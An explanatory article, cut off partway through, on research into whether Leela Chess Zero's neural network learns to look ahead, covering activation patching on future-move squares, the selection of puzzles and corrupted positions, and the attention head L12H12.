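# Do chess-playing neural networks look ahead? Evidence from activation patching in Leela Chess Zero

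## What is Leela's network, and what would looking ahead inside it mean?

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine, a program that takes a position and returns a move. It combines a neural network, which gives every legal move a probability and forecasts the result of the game, with a search procedure, which works through possible continuations and runs the network on the new positions it reaches. The network can also play without the search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. It is then clearly weaker than the best humans but far better than most amateurs.

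Human players of that strength calculate, working out how the opponent will answer a move and what they will play next, and hand-written engines do the same on a larger scale. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues argued that Leela's network does something comparable within a single evaluation of the board, at least in some sharp positions. On their account, it represents future moves, and those representations help determine the move it picks now. The significance of this claim depends on how the network works and what counts as looking ahead. The claim is about Leela's network, meaning the neural network alone, and not the Leela engine, which combines the network with search.

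### How an engine looks ahead

A conventional engine looks ahead by building a tree. It lists the legal moves in the current position, then the legal replies to each, then the answers to those replies. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a position offers roughly 30 legal moves on average, so three steps lead to about 27,000 positions. The engine applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position, at the ends of the branches. It then carries the scores back to the current position, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a technical report from the Leela project, describes traditional engines as tree search plus a handcrafted evaluation function. Stockfish, the best-known engine of this family, now uses a small, fast neural network instead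 of the handcrafted formula, but it still searches the tree.

Chess players usually count White's turn and Black's turn together as one move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, which players call a ply or half-move. The first move is the one to choose now, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the first player's next move. The principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides. Every move has a source square, which the piece leaves, and a target square, where it lands.

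The paper's running example is a puzzle with White to play. Squares are named by a column letter, a to h, and a row number, 1 to 8. Black's king is in the corner on h8. The only winning move is to put a white knight on g6, with check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. That pawn was shielding the king along the h-column, so White's rook can now move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. After the first two moves, White has lost a knight and has nothing to show for it until the third. The first move's target square is g6, and the third move's is h4.

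A network of Leela's size is too slow to run on every branch of a full tree, so the Leela engine grows its tree selectively, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, in the 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a later study of the same network, set out the rule. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

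$$Q(a)+\frac{c\,p_a\sqrt{T}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability that the network gives the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $T$ is the total number of tries over all moves from that position, and $Q(a)$ is the average result the search has found after the move. The factor $c$ sets how much the search explores. When a path reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the engine passes the forecast (probability of a win minus probability of a loss) back up the path. The sign flips at every ply because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

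Suppose the network gives the knight move in the puzzle a low probability. The search then visits it rarely at first. Once one of those visits reaches the rook move, the engine scores the position as checkmate using the rules of chess, not the network. $Q$ for the knight move then rises, and the search visits it more often. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

The Leela engine looks ahead because programmers wrote a tree search into it. The network on its own has no tree search and gets only one forward pass, a single run of the input through its layers. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Daniel Filan that the question was whether such networks are just very good at choosing moves heuristically or do something closer to what humans and hand-written programs do. The experiments therefore used the network without the search, so that any look-ahead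 they found would have been learned in training.

### A vector for every square

The network they studied is called T82-768x15x24h. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 15 layers, 24 attention heads in each layer and 768 numbers for each square. Jenner and colleagues say it has 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Sandmann and colleagues say roughly 95 million, but none of the results depend on the difference. Ruoss and colleagues, who used a T82 network as a benchmark opponent, call it convolutional, the older design that earlier Leela networks shared with AlphaZero. This looks like a mistake, because the dimensions they list match this network's, and both groups that examined the network's internals worked with its attention heads. Leela's website did not document the architecture at the time, which may explain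 the error.

Leela's network takes a sequence of 64 squares as input, much as a language model takes a sequence of words or word fragments. For each square, the input records which piece stands there, if any, from the point of view of the player to move. It also records which other squares some piece could reach from that square in one move, ignoring whatever else is on the board. The network therefore does not have to learn from scratch that d4 and h4, for example, are connected.

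From then on, the network keeps for each square a vector of 768 numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector, adds the result to it and rescales the total. Information that one layer adds can last through many later layers or change along the way. Researchers call all such internal numbers activations.

An *attention head* is the part that moves information between squares. It assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in all, and for each receiving square $i$ it adds up contributions from the sending squares $j$:

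$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,V h_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{32}}+s_{ij}\right).$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual-stream vector at square $j$ and $V$ is a learned matrix. The head computes a short query vector $q_i$ from the receiving square and a short key vector $k_j$ from the sending square. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Leela adds the term $s_{ij}$ to standard attention. A module called smolgen computes this term from the whole board, so the weights can depend on more than the two squares. If the weight from h4 to g6 is close to one, nearly all the information the head copies to g6 comes from h4.

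Attention in Leela's network lets any square draw on any other, unlike in a language model that writes text, where a word can draw only on the words before it. Each layer then passes every square's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. Information therefore moves between squares only in the attention heads, and any looking ahead the network does has to fit into 15 rounds of attention.

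At the end sits the policy head, which computes a *logit* for each move. A logit is a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The policy head derives one vector $u$ from the final state of the move's source square and another, $w$, from the final state of its target square, and multiplies them together. A softmax over the legal moves then turns logits into probabilities:

$$z_m=u_{\text{source}(m)}\cdot w_{\text{target}(m)},\qquad p_m=\frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{z_{m'}}}.$$

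Pawn promotions need some extra components. A second output, the value head, uses the same 15 layers to predict a win, a draw or a loss.

Because of the policy head's form, whatever favours the knight move must be in the vectors of just two squares by the last layer, the knight's starting square and g6. Information about h4 can affect that move's logit only if an attention head has moved it to one of those squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. For the mating rook move, that would be h4 or d4. The architecture doesn't require this, but the guess gave them specific squares to examine.

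They measure an intervention's effect by the change in the correct move's *log odds*. If the move has probability $p$, its log odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%. A fall of 1 takes a move from 50% to 27%, but from 99% only to 97%. Adding a constant to one move's logit, with the other logits unchanged, shifts that move's log odds by the same constant. The measure therefore reflects how much an intervention changed the move's logit relative to the others, whatever the move's initial probability.

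Jenner and colleagues modified the network before their experiments. They wanted to make small artificial changes to positions, but the released network takes in the last eight board states, including the current one, so they would have had to invent a plausible past for each altered board. They tried feeding in blanks, repeats of the current board and made-up histories. The output usually barely changed, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they fine-tuned the network, training it a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The fine-tuned version was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games between the two. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which extends their experiments, also uses the fine-tuned version. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original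 and recovered each puzzle's history from the game it came from.

### What the network learned to copy

This network plays without search, but it learned from data that search produced.

Leela follows the recipe of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. A network guides a tree search, the search picks the moves of a game, and at every position the program records how the search divided its visits among the legal moves. Training then adjusts the policy head to reproduce that division from the board alone. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, the target is $\pi(a)=N(a)/\sum_b N(b)$, and the quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy

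$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p_a .$$

If the search spent 540 of 600 visits on the knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 90%. The value head learns from the final result of the game.

As Jenner and colleagues explain, this version of the network learned from the searches of an earlier model and did not take part in the self-play loop. Later Leela networks learn in much the same way. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which uses the newer network BT4, stresses that the released network only imitates recorded search statistics. *Chessformer* (2026), on the current Leela architecture, describes the training as distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another, from games in which the search used 600 nodes per move. It also reports that networks taught by convolutional networks and those taught by transformers ended up virtually equal in strength, and takes this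 as a sign that the quality of the search's play matters far more than the kind of network inside it.

Training would reward look-ahead, because the visit counts depend on what happens several plies later and a network that could work out part of that internally would match them better. But the cross-entropy depends only on the final probabilities, so a network that had learned enough typical combinations, and could tell when each of them works, would score just as well without looking ahead.

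### How strong is it without search?

Published estimates of the network's rating differ by several hundred points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent, but ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. Jenner and colleagues cite LazyBot, a bot on the free chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network and reached over 2600 in both blitz and rapid games. Its network was slightly smaller than theirs and probably somewhat weaker. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner guessed a rating of around 2400 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, and added that this was tricky to estimate. Sandmann and colleagues put the network itself on Lichess and, in October 2026, recorded ratings of 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, each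 plus or minus 45.

Most of the spread in ratings probably comes from differences in opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' own searchless network was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess and 2299 against bots. They offer three possible reasons. Humans resign lost positions while bots play on, which gives a network that is slow to finish a won game the chance to spoil it. Most humans on the site rarely play bots, so the two rating scales may have diverged. Bots may also punish an occasional tactical mistake more severely. Sandmann and colleagues' bots played only other bots, and many of their games were repeats because they always chose the top move after the opening. The problem appears even within one site, where their network's bullet rating is about 200 points above its blitz rating, although it computes the same move probabilities at any time control. LazyBot's 2600 rating may have a similar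 explanation, though Jenner and colleagues give no breakdown of its opponents.

A comparison within a single pool is more informative, and it shows that one forward pass of Leela's network does not replace search. In a tournament among programs that Ruoss and colleagues organised, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. On their 10,000 Lichess puzzles, the network completely solved 88.6% on its own and 99.6% with search.

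Newer Leela networks are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) says that BT4 plays at grandmaster level using its policy alone, and reports that it won five straight games against a human player rated above 2100. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, so the match is only weak evidence of grandmaster strength.

The strength of Leela's network is weaker evidence of search than it seems. The network was trained to copy the conclusions of a search, and strength alone cannot show whether it also learned any of the steps that led to them. Jenner writes in his post that, before running any experiments, he had felt fairly convinced that a network this strong had to be doing something search-like, and many chess players would share that intuition.

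### What could lead the network to the knight move

If the network gives the knight move to g6 in the earlier puzzle a high probability, several quite different computations could have produced that probability, and they leave different traces.

The simplest is a *heuristic*, a rule that rates a move by features of the current position, without considering any particular later move. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to rate highly from its geometry alone. In the puzzle, the obvious heuristics conflict, since a check next to a cornered king is often strong but putting a knight where a pawn can take it is usually a blunder. A network that chose its move by weighing such rules would need information about g6, the king and the pawn. It would have no special need for information about h4, which the first move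 does not touch, so scrambling the activations there should do about as much damage as scrambling them on any other uninvolved square.

A more demanding kind of pattern, the *multi-move pattern*, is a learned configuration that signals a good first move because certain later moves are available, without the network working through those moves. The idea comes from p.b., who used this puzzle in a comment on Jenner's post. A network might first learn that the knight move tends to be good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-column. With more training it would learn the exceptions, for instance that the combination fails when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a network would depend on information about h4, so an experimenter who disturbed that square would see the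 knight move lose probability, and would find information moving from h4 to g6. But these patterns should lack generality, because each has its own list of conditions, and the network would miss a defence that never came up in training.

*Look-ahead* means representing future moves along a line of play and using them to choose the present move. In the puzzle, a network that looks ahead would represent the rook's arrival on h4 as a future move, work out what the rook would attack from there, and raise the score of the knight move as a result. If the network does this, the specific third move should be readable from some of its activations, and interfering with those activations should have an unusually large effect. Some attention heads should also do the same job across positions that have little in common except an upcoming rook move. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an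 attractive mate and look for a move that prepares it, or might take candidate moves one by one and work out what follows each, and that the experiments do not distinguish these.

People disagree about where pattern recognition ends and look-ahead begins. Jenner replied to the commenter that the two lie on a continuum, since a rule about one exact arrangement of pieces can be broadened to cover its mirror image, then every rook mate along a column, then mates by other pieces. He placed Leela's network somewhere in the middle. The commenter accepted that there need be no sharp boundary, but argued that a system that only recognises familiar configurations is still recognising patterns, however broad they are.

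*Search* is look-ahead plus a comparison between lines. The network would have to follow the knight line and at least one alternative far enough to compare them, so traces of both should be present during the same forward pass, and disrupting one line should push the choice towards the other. A network can look ahead without searching. In his post, Jenner describes a network that follows a single promising line and, if that line turns out badly, uses a heuristic to choose a safe-looking move. He suspected that Leela's network does sometimes compare lines, but the 2024 paper claims only look-ahead, and its puzzles all have one clearly best continuation.

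## What happens when activations on future-move squares are replaced?

If Leela's network chooses the knight sacrifice on g6 by looking ahead to the rook's move to h4, then changing its activations on h4 should weaken its preference for the sacrifice far more than changing those on a square that plays no part in the combination. Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles with *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the same part from a run on a different input. They found that the third move's destination square is unusually important for choosing the first move, though most of their puzzles are of one kind, in which the player sacrifices a piece.

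### Swapping the vector of one square

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing some activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activations carry information about which landmark the sentence names. The swap doesn't show how the model handles English grammar, because both sentences have the same grammar.

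For a chess puzzle, the steps are these:

1. Run the network on the puzzle as it stands (the clean run) and note the probability $p$ of the correct move.
2. Run it on a *corrupted position*, a slightly altered copy of the puzzle in which the correct move no longer works, and save the vector of every square after every layer.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, pause after one layer, say layer 10, and overwrite the vector of one square, say h4, with the vector saved for h4 at layer 10 of the corrupted run.
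4. Let the remaining layers finish and note the new probability $p'$ of the same move.

The effect of the swap is the *log-odds reduction*,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p'}{1-p'},$$

which is positive if the swap hurt the correct move. Covering all 64 squares and 15 layers takes 960 patched runs per puzzle.

In the running example, the corrupted position adds a piece on h6. The knight can still give check on g6, and the pawn can still take the knight, but the piece on h6 prevents mate by blocking the rook on h4 from checking the king on h8. The square h4 is empty in both positions, so any difference between its two vectors at layer 10 must have come from other squares through the attention heads. The swap transfers only that difference.

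Jenner and colleagues copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, this tests whether information is necessary. The network starts with everything it needs to find the knight move, and the test is whether it does worse when one piece of that information is replaced. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run would instead test whether the information is sufficient, that is, whether restoring h4 alone would bring back the knight move.

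Neither result implies the other. If the knight move scores well only when h4 and g8 both hold favourable information, both squares are necessary, and spoiling either one lowers the score. But when both are spoiled, repairing only one does not raise it. If either square is enough on its own, spoiling h4 has no effect because the information on g8 is sufficient. An experimenter who only spoiled squares would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use h4.

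A large log-odds reduction is therefore good evidence that the network uses what is on a square, while a small one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which backup components take over when an experimenter disrupts the usual ones, and cite a study in which the backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution. If Leela's network has anything similar, patching will understate how much the network relies on a square.

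### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues took their positions from the Lichess puzzle collection because they wanted ones that could not be judged correctly at a glance. They did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, since even human players judge many quiet positions without doing so.

The experiments started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess's software had extracted from games between humans. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and the same is true at each of that player's later turns. The database also records the principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long so that there was a third move to study. The player usually has to find two moves, sometimes three, and rarely more.

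Many of these puzzles are easy, so Jenner and colleagues filtered them using Little Demon 2, a much weaker network from the Leela project. It is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, roughly 1/280 the size of the network under study. They kept a puzzle only if Little Demon 2 assigned a probability of at most 10% to every move the player had to find. In the running example, this condition applies to the checkmate as well as the sacrifice. Even after the pawn has taken on g6 and opened the h-column, the small network gives the mating rook move no more than 10%.

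Leela's network, by contrast, had to give at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves. For the third move, the network was run afresh on the position after the first two, so meeting this condition doesn't require it to represent the third move from the start. The small network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, the second move, so that the line was forced. If Black had two equally good answers to the knight check, there might be two different third moves, and it would be unclear which square to examine.

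About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, met the criteria. Most of the rest were excluded because the small network could solve them. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601 puzzles.

The reason for keeping only solved puzzles changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Jenner and colleagues wrote that if the network fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line at all. The published version says only that it is unclear which line to look for in a failed puzzle, because the network may be following any of many wrong ones. A later result supports this more cautious wording. Sandmann and colleagues found a somewhat smaller third-move effect in 8,648 puzzles that the network gets wrong even though one of its intermediate layers ranks the right move first.

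Jenner and colleagues say that they set the thresholds by looking through a few puzzles by hand, and did not tune them on the results of their experiments. But they decided to filter out easy puzzles after seeing early results. Jenner writes in his post that the group began with ordinary tactics puzzles and got promising but noisy results, often with small effects. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. The filter was reasonable, because a puzzle that a tiny network can solve may not require look-ahead. But it means that the average effects describe a set of puzzles that the group adopted partly because the effects were clearer there.

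### Making the corrupted positions

The corrupted run could use any other position. But when the group patched in activations from another puzzle chosen at random, Jenner writes, many parts of the network seemed important, which did little to narrow down the interesting ones. Two unrelated puzzles have different pieces on most squares, different threats to the kings and different material. A vector for h4 taken from another game reflects all these differences, so patching it into the clean run disrupts the network whether or not h4 has anything to do with the third move.

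Small changes made by hand worked better, as long as they changed the best move for a reason that wasn't obvious. Doing this for thousands of puzzles required an automatic test of whether the reason was obvious, and the small network was used again for this.

For each puzzle, a program generated every position that differs from the original by one of these changes:

- one extra pawn of either colour on an empty square;
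- one pawn fewer;
- one piece other than a pawn on a different empty square, whether or not it could legally move there.

Removing illegal positions, such as those in which the side not to move is in check, typically left a few hundred candidates. The remaining positions had to meet three conditions. First, Leela's network had to give the originally best move a probability below 10% in the corrupted position, because otherwise there would be no loss for patching to trace. Second, the small network's log odds for that move could fall by at most 0.2, so a move at 10% could drop only to about 8.3%. This removed crude changes, such as an enemy pawn that directly attacks the square where the piece would land. Third, the difference between the forecast chances of winning and losing could rise by no more than 0.1, which removed positions that became much better for the player. In such positions,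 the original move is often no longer best only because the player can now capture something else, perhaps an undefended queen.

Of the candidates still left, the program kept the one that changed the small network's move probabilities the least. If $P$ and $Q$ are that network's probabilities for the original and the corrupted position, and $M$ is their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

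$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.

The small network responds almost identically to the two resulting positions, while the larger network's probability for the best move falls from at least 50% in the original to less than 10% in the corrupted version. The move's log odds therefore fall by more than $\log 9\approx2.2$. Replacing the vectors of all 64 squares at once would reproduce the corrupted run and cause the same fall, which gives a scale for the effects of patching.

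Keeping the change small also helps with a general weakness of patching. In a patched run, 63 squares hold vectors from one position and the remaining square holds a vector from another, and this combination may never arise when the network runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patched states often differ from those a network normally produces, and argues that they can activate hidden pathways that would otherwise stay inactive. An experimenter might then credit a square with a role it doesn't have in normal play. This risk should be smaller when the two runs are similar. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues which found that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations. Nobody seems to have measured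 this distance for the chess experiments, but a single pawn is about the smallest difference possible between two chess positions.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the running example, replacing activations in an early layer does the most damage on h6, the square that the corruption changed. In the middle layers, it does the most damage on h4, where the rook would give mate, and in the late layers on g6, where the knight would land. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order, with the most damage first on the corrupted square, then on the target square of the third move, and finally on the target square of the first move.

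The beginning and end of this sequence follow from how the network works. At the input, the two runs differ only on the corrupted square (or on two squares, if a piece has moved), so most of the difference is still there for the first few layers. At the end, the policy head computes the knight move's logit from the vectors of the knight's starting square and g6, so replacing the activations on g6 directly affects that logit.

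The middle step of the sequence is the important result, because nothing in the architecture requires information about h6 to pass through h4. It could go straight to g6, collect on the black king's square, or spread thinly over the board. Jenner and colleagues had guessed in advance that the network would store information about a future move on that move's squares, and the third move's target square does hold something the network needs. Patching that square in layer 10 reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average. The largest effect among the other squares averages 0.55 ± 0.01.

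What 1.88 means as a probability depends on where the move starts. Solving the definition of $\Delta$ for the new probability gives

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

At 50% the odds are one to one. Multiplying them by $e^{-1.88}\approx0.153$ gives odds of 0.153 to one, and 0.153/1.153 is about 13%. The same reduction looks quite different from other starting points:

| Probability before the swap | After a reduction of 1.88 | After a reduction of 0.55 |
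|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 75% | 31% | 63% |
| 90% | 58% | 84% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% |

The table shows that the effect of a 1.88 reduction in log odds depends on the move's starting probability. The filter removed every puzzle in which the correct move started below 50%, so a reduction of this size could lower its probability no further than 13%. A move that starts at 90% would still be the network's top choice. The mean of 1.88 indicates that the third move's target square contributes a good deal to the score of the first move, but it doesn't measure how often the swap would make the network play a different move.

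The figure of 0.55 is not the effect of a typical square. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues set aside the corrupted square and the target squares of the first and third moves, took the single largest log-odds reduction among the remaining 61, and then averaged these maxima over all the puzzles. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect of square $j$ in puzzle $i$, and there are $n$ puzzles, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_j\Delta_{ij}\;\ge\;\max_j\frac1n\sum_i\Delta_{ij}.$$

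The left-hand side is the paper's baseline. It takes the largest effect in each puzzle, so it can't be lower than the average for the best fixed square. If one of the 61 squares had an effect of 1 in each puzzle and the rest had none, but that square kept changing, the baseline would be 1 even though any particular square would average almost nothing. The third move's target square is set by the principal variation before the experiment begins, so every puzzle in which it has no effect lowers its average. The 61 squares also include some that a network looking ahead might well use, such as those the pieces leave and, in longer puzzles, the targets of later moves. The comparison of 1.88 with 0.55 therefore probably understates how unusual the third move's target is.

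The effect varies widely between puzzles. The error of ±0.04 is two standard errors, so one standard error is 0.02. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of puzzles (about 22,500) gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 × 150 = 3, which is larger than the mean. Some puzzles must therefore show very large reductions and many others little or none. This fits Jenner's statement in his post that the third move's target matters in a considerable share of puzzles, but not in all of them.

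A corruption might fall on the third move's target square itself, for instance by putting a pawn on h4, and patching h4 would then mean patching the corrupted square. Sandmann and colleagues excluded cases in which the squares of interest overlap, leaving 12,080 solved puzzles, and still found an outsized effect in the middle and late layers that fades after layer 11. They pooled the third move's target with those of later moves, so their test does not exactly repeat the original experiment, but it makes overlap an unlikely explanation for the main result.

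Another oddity is that the effect of the remaining squares rises sharply in the last layer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* traces this rise to the square where the network's preferred move in the corrupted position would land. Copying that square's vector into the clean run raises the logit of that rival move, which lowers the log odds of the correct move even though the network still has all its information about the correct move. The rise comes too late in the network to affect the comparison at layer 10, but it shows that log odds can fall because a rival move's logit rises, as well as because the correct move's logit falls.

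Jenner and colleagues repeated the measurement with the value head, using the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move, and found similar results. This shows that the information on the third move's target square also contributes to the network's forecast of the game's outcome, but it is not really a second test, because both heads depend on the same 15 layers.

These results are evidence against the simplest explanation of how the network solves such puzzles, which is that a heuristic rates the knight move by its surface features. They don't distinguish look-ahead from a learned multi-move pattern, because such a pattern would depend on h4 just as much.

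### The opponent's reply and the squares the pieces leave

When the opponent's reply, the second move, lands on a different square from the first and third moves, patching that square has no effect comparable to patching the third move's square. Yet a player who calculates the knight sacrifice has to consider the pawn taking the knight, since the rook's check on h4 works only once that pawn has left the h-column.

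Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons but commit to neither. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, which is plausible because the filter requires even the small network to give it a probability of at least 50%. Or losing information about the reply may not make the network less likely to choose the first move. If the network missed that the pawn can take the knight, it would rate the knight check no lower, and possibly higher.

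Another possible reason is that patching can reveal only what differs between the clean and corrupted runs. In the running example, the pawn takes the knight in both positions, but the rook then gives mate in only one. If the opponent's reply is usually the same in both runs, the information the network stores about it is also the same, so swapping it has no effect, however much the network depends on it. Corruptions that changed the opponent's best reply but left the rest of the line intact would be a fairer test of the second move.

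*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* divides the puzzles into finer groups according to which moves share a target square. No group shows a significant direct effect for a second or fourth move (the opponent's replies) on a separate square. Probes, small models trained to read facts from the network's activations, do recover information about those moves, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. The role of the opponent's reply therefore remains open, which is a gap in the evidence if look-ahead means stepping through a line one move at a time.

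The network appears to keep most of the important information on target squares rather than source squares, for both the first and third moves. This is puzzling because the policy head combines a vector from the source square with one from the target square, and the two enter the formula in the same way. The reasoning that led Jenner and colleagues to look at h4 therefore applied equally to d4, the rook's starting square, and they say they don't know for certain why the network favors target squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* confirms that source squares have a negligible effect, even after sorting the puzzles by how the source squares coincide with other squares in the line. The original guess was that future moves would leave traces on their source or target squares, but the experiments support this only for target squares.

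### Mostly sacrifices

The puzzle filter also changed the mix of positions. The first and second moves land on the same square in 47% of puzzles in the original collection, but in 83% after filtering. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece on that square and the opponent captures it. A weak network evaluates sacrifices as blunders, so the small network fails these puzzles and the filter keeps them.

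Jenner and colleagues split the puzzles by whether the first two moves land on the same square, then repeated every experiment on both groups. When the moves land on different squares, the patching results keep the same general pattern, but the effects are noticeably weaker. The researchers suggest, without investigating further, that some parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices, or that sacrifices are for some reason more "interesting" to it.

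The average of 1.88 is therefore mainly a figure about sacrifices. They show the results for the two groups as curves, but it's possible to work out roughly how much the mix could matter. If $a$ is the mean effect at layer 10 in puzzles where the first two moves share a target square, and $b$ is the mean in the rest, then

$$0.83\,a+0.17\,b=1.88.$$

If $b$ is between 0 and $a$, then $a$ must lie between 1.88 and 2.27. Reweighting the two groups to their original shares, 47% and 53%, gives a mean between 1.06 and 1.88. This corrects for the change in mix but not for the other ways in which the filtered puzzles are harder, and the baseline of 0.55 would also change. Even if the third move's target had no effect outside the shared-square puzzles, the overall mean would still be above zero.

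Interpretation is also harder when two moves share a target square. If the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, a large effect on g6 might reflect information about the sacrifice, the capture or both, and patching the whole vector can't separate these possibilities. The first move can be separated from the second in the smaller group of about 3,800 puzzles, where the second move's target counts as one of the other squares. In that group, the first move's target has a much larger effect than any of those other squares, as it must in the late layers.

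### How far the filtering limits the claim

Although the puzzles were heavily selected, in one sense the selection could not have produced the result. The filter uses only the probabilities that the two networks give to moves, not what the larger network stores on any square. As Sandmann and colleagues say of their own sets, the filter does not select for look-ahead mechanisms, so any that turn up are not there by construction. The effect also appears in puzzles that the network answers wrongly, so it doesn't depend on keeping only the successes.

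The choice of corruptions affects the result more directly. The procedure favours changes that ruin the best move without changing how it looks on the surface, and one way to do that is to spoil a later move in the line, as the obstacle on h6 does. Patching then traces the effects of that change. When the corruptions mostly break the third move, we should expect information about that move to matter somewhere in the network. Where and when the information appears is more informative. By the middle layers, it is on the third move's destination square as well as the altered square, and the first move's score depends on the information at the destination square. These corruptions cannot show how much the third move contributes to the network's decisions in general, compared with king safety or material balance.

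The patching experiments also leave out the 97.5% of puzzles that the filter removed and the ordinary positions that never become puzzles. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no conclusions about inputs outside the set tested, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, lists explanations that cover only a narrow dataset among the method's main risks. Jenner and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions, and say that understanding its role across all positions would require knowing how the network combines it with simple heuristics.

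A reader of Jenner's post wondered whether similar methods could one day forecast what an AI system is planning. Jenner replied that the mechanisms found in Leela seemed much less common in random positions, though he called this evidence anecdotal. He added that much of the network's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game.

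## How does information about a future move reach the present one?

By layer 10, Leela's network depends on information stored at h4, where the rook would give mate. That information can affect the score of the knight sacrifice only if attention heads move it to g6 or the knight's starting square in the few remaining layers. Jenner and colleagues found one head that often does this, and a larger group of heads that seem to help the network work out what the rook would do on h4.

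The paper describes the single head as moving information "backward in time" and the group as moving it forward, where time means the order of moves in the game. The network processes the current position only once, and its layers always run from first to last. The single head copies information from the square of a later move, h4, to the square of an earlier one, g6. The heads in the group copy it from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

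### Patching one attention head at a time

To find which attention heads matter, the researchers used activation patching again, replacing the output of one head at a time instead of the vector of one square. Of the network's 360 heads, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest. The numbering starts at zero, so L12H12 is in the thirteenth of the 15 layers.

Its average effect is about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the 1.88 from patching the third move's target square in layer 10. Log-odds effects don't have to add up, but the gap suggests that information also leaves that square by other routes.

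Vasil Georgiev, who ran several of the project's exploratory experiments, first noticed L12H12 and guessed its function from its attention weights. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights is the one for copying from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the running example, that is the weight from h4 to g6.

The largest weight falls on this pair in about 30% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if it fell on a pair at random. Beating chance is weak evidence by itself, because attention weights never spread evenly over the board. But the principal variation determines the pair before anyone looks at the weights, and a head unconnected to the third move would be unlikely to put its largest weight there so often. In the other 70% of puzzles, this weight may still be substantial even though another is larger.

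A large weight shows that the head copies a lot of information from h4 to g6, but not that the network's choice depends on the copy.

### Setting a single weight to zero

To test that, Jenner and colleagues used *zero ablation*, which sets a component or a single weight to zero and leaves everything else alone. Unlike patching, it puts nothing in place of what it removes. If $A_{g6,h4}$ is the weight with which L12H12 copies from h4 to g6, and $V h_{h4}$ is what it copies, the head's output on g6 becomes

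$$\text{out}'_{g6}=\text{out}_{g6}-A_{g6,h4}\,V h_{h4}.$$

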